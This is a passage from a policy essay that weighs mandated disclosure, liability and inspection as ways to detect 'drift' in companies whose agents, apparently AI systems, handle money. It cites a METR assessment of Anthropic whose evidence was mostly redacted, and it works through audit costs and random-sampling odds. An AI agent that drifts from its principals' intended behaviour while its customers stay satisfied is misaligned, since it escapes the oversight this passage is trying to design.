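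One reply in The Regulatory Review accused Ben-Shahar and Schneider of ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. Another reply there agreed that disclosure usually fails but called it a "fig leaf" for a lack of real regulation. The skeptics' evidence is mostly about ordinary people faced with fine print, whereas a regulator can hire specialists and search filings with software. But the CFTC's early trouble with swap data shows that regulators can also receive reports they cannot use.

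In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) advise policymakers to decide which problems need a serious response and then find a response that would help. For drift, the main alternatives to disclosure are liability and inspection. Liability requires someone to suffer harm and trace it to the company, but the drifted broker's customers are happy.

Inspectors could examine things that no form covers, but the public may have to take their word for what they find. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, is an example. METR had extensive access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence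 had several plausible interpretations, so even a government inspector who saw everything might remain unsure.

Inspection also takes a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues expect 22 audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or roughly 45 hours each. At that rate, inspecting all 100,000 companies in the earlier example would take about 4.5 million hours, while inspecting only the 314 or so that two independent signals had flagged would take about 14,000. A freight broker should be easier to audit than an AI laboratory, but inspectors would still need a way to choose which companies to visit. The skeptics would have a stronger case if inspectors found drift as often at randomly chosen companies as at those whose filings had raised suspicion.

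A regulator could gather evidence on all four views by inspecting a random sample of companies, as the IRS does with tax returns, and checking which earlier disclosures had predicted drift. If only 1 company in 1,000 had drifted, 1,000 inspections would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one case, so the regulator would need a very large sample or one drawn mainly from companies whose agents control the most money.
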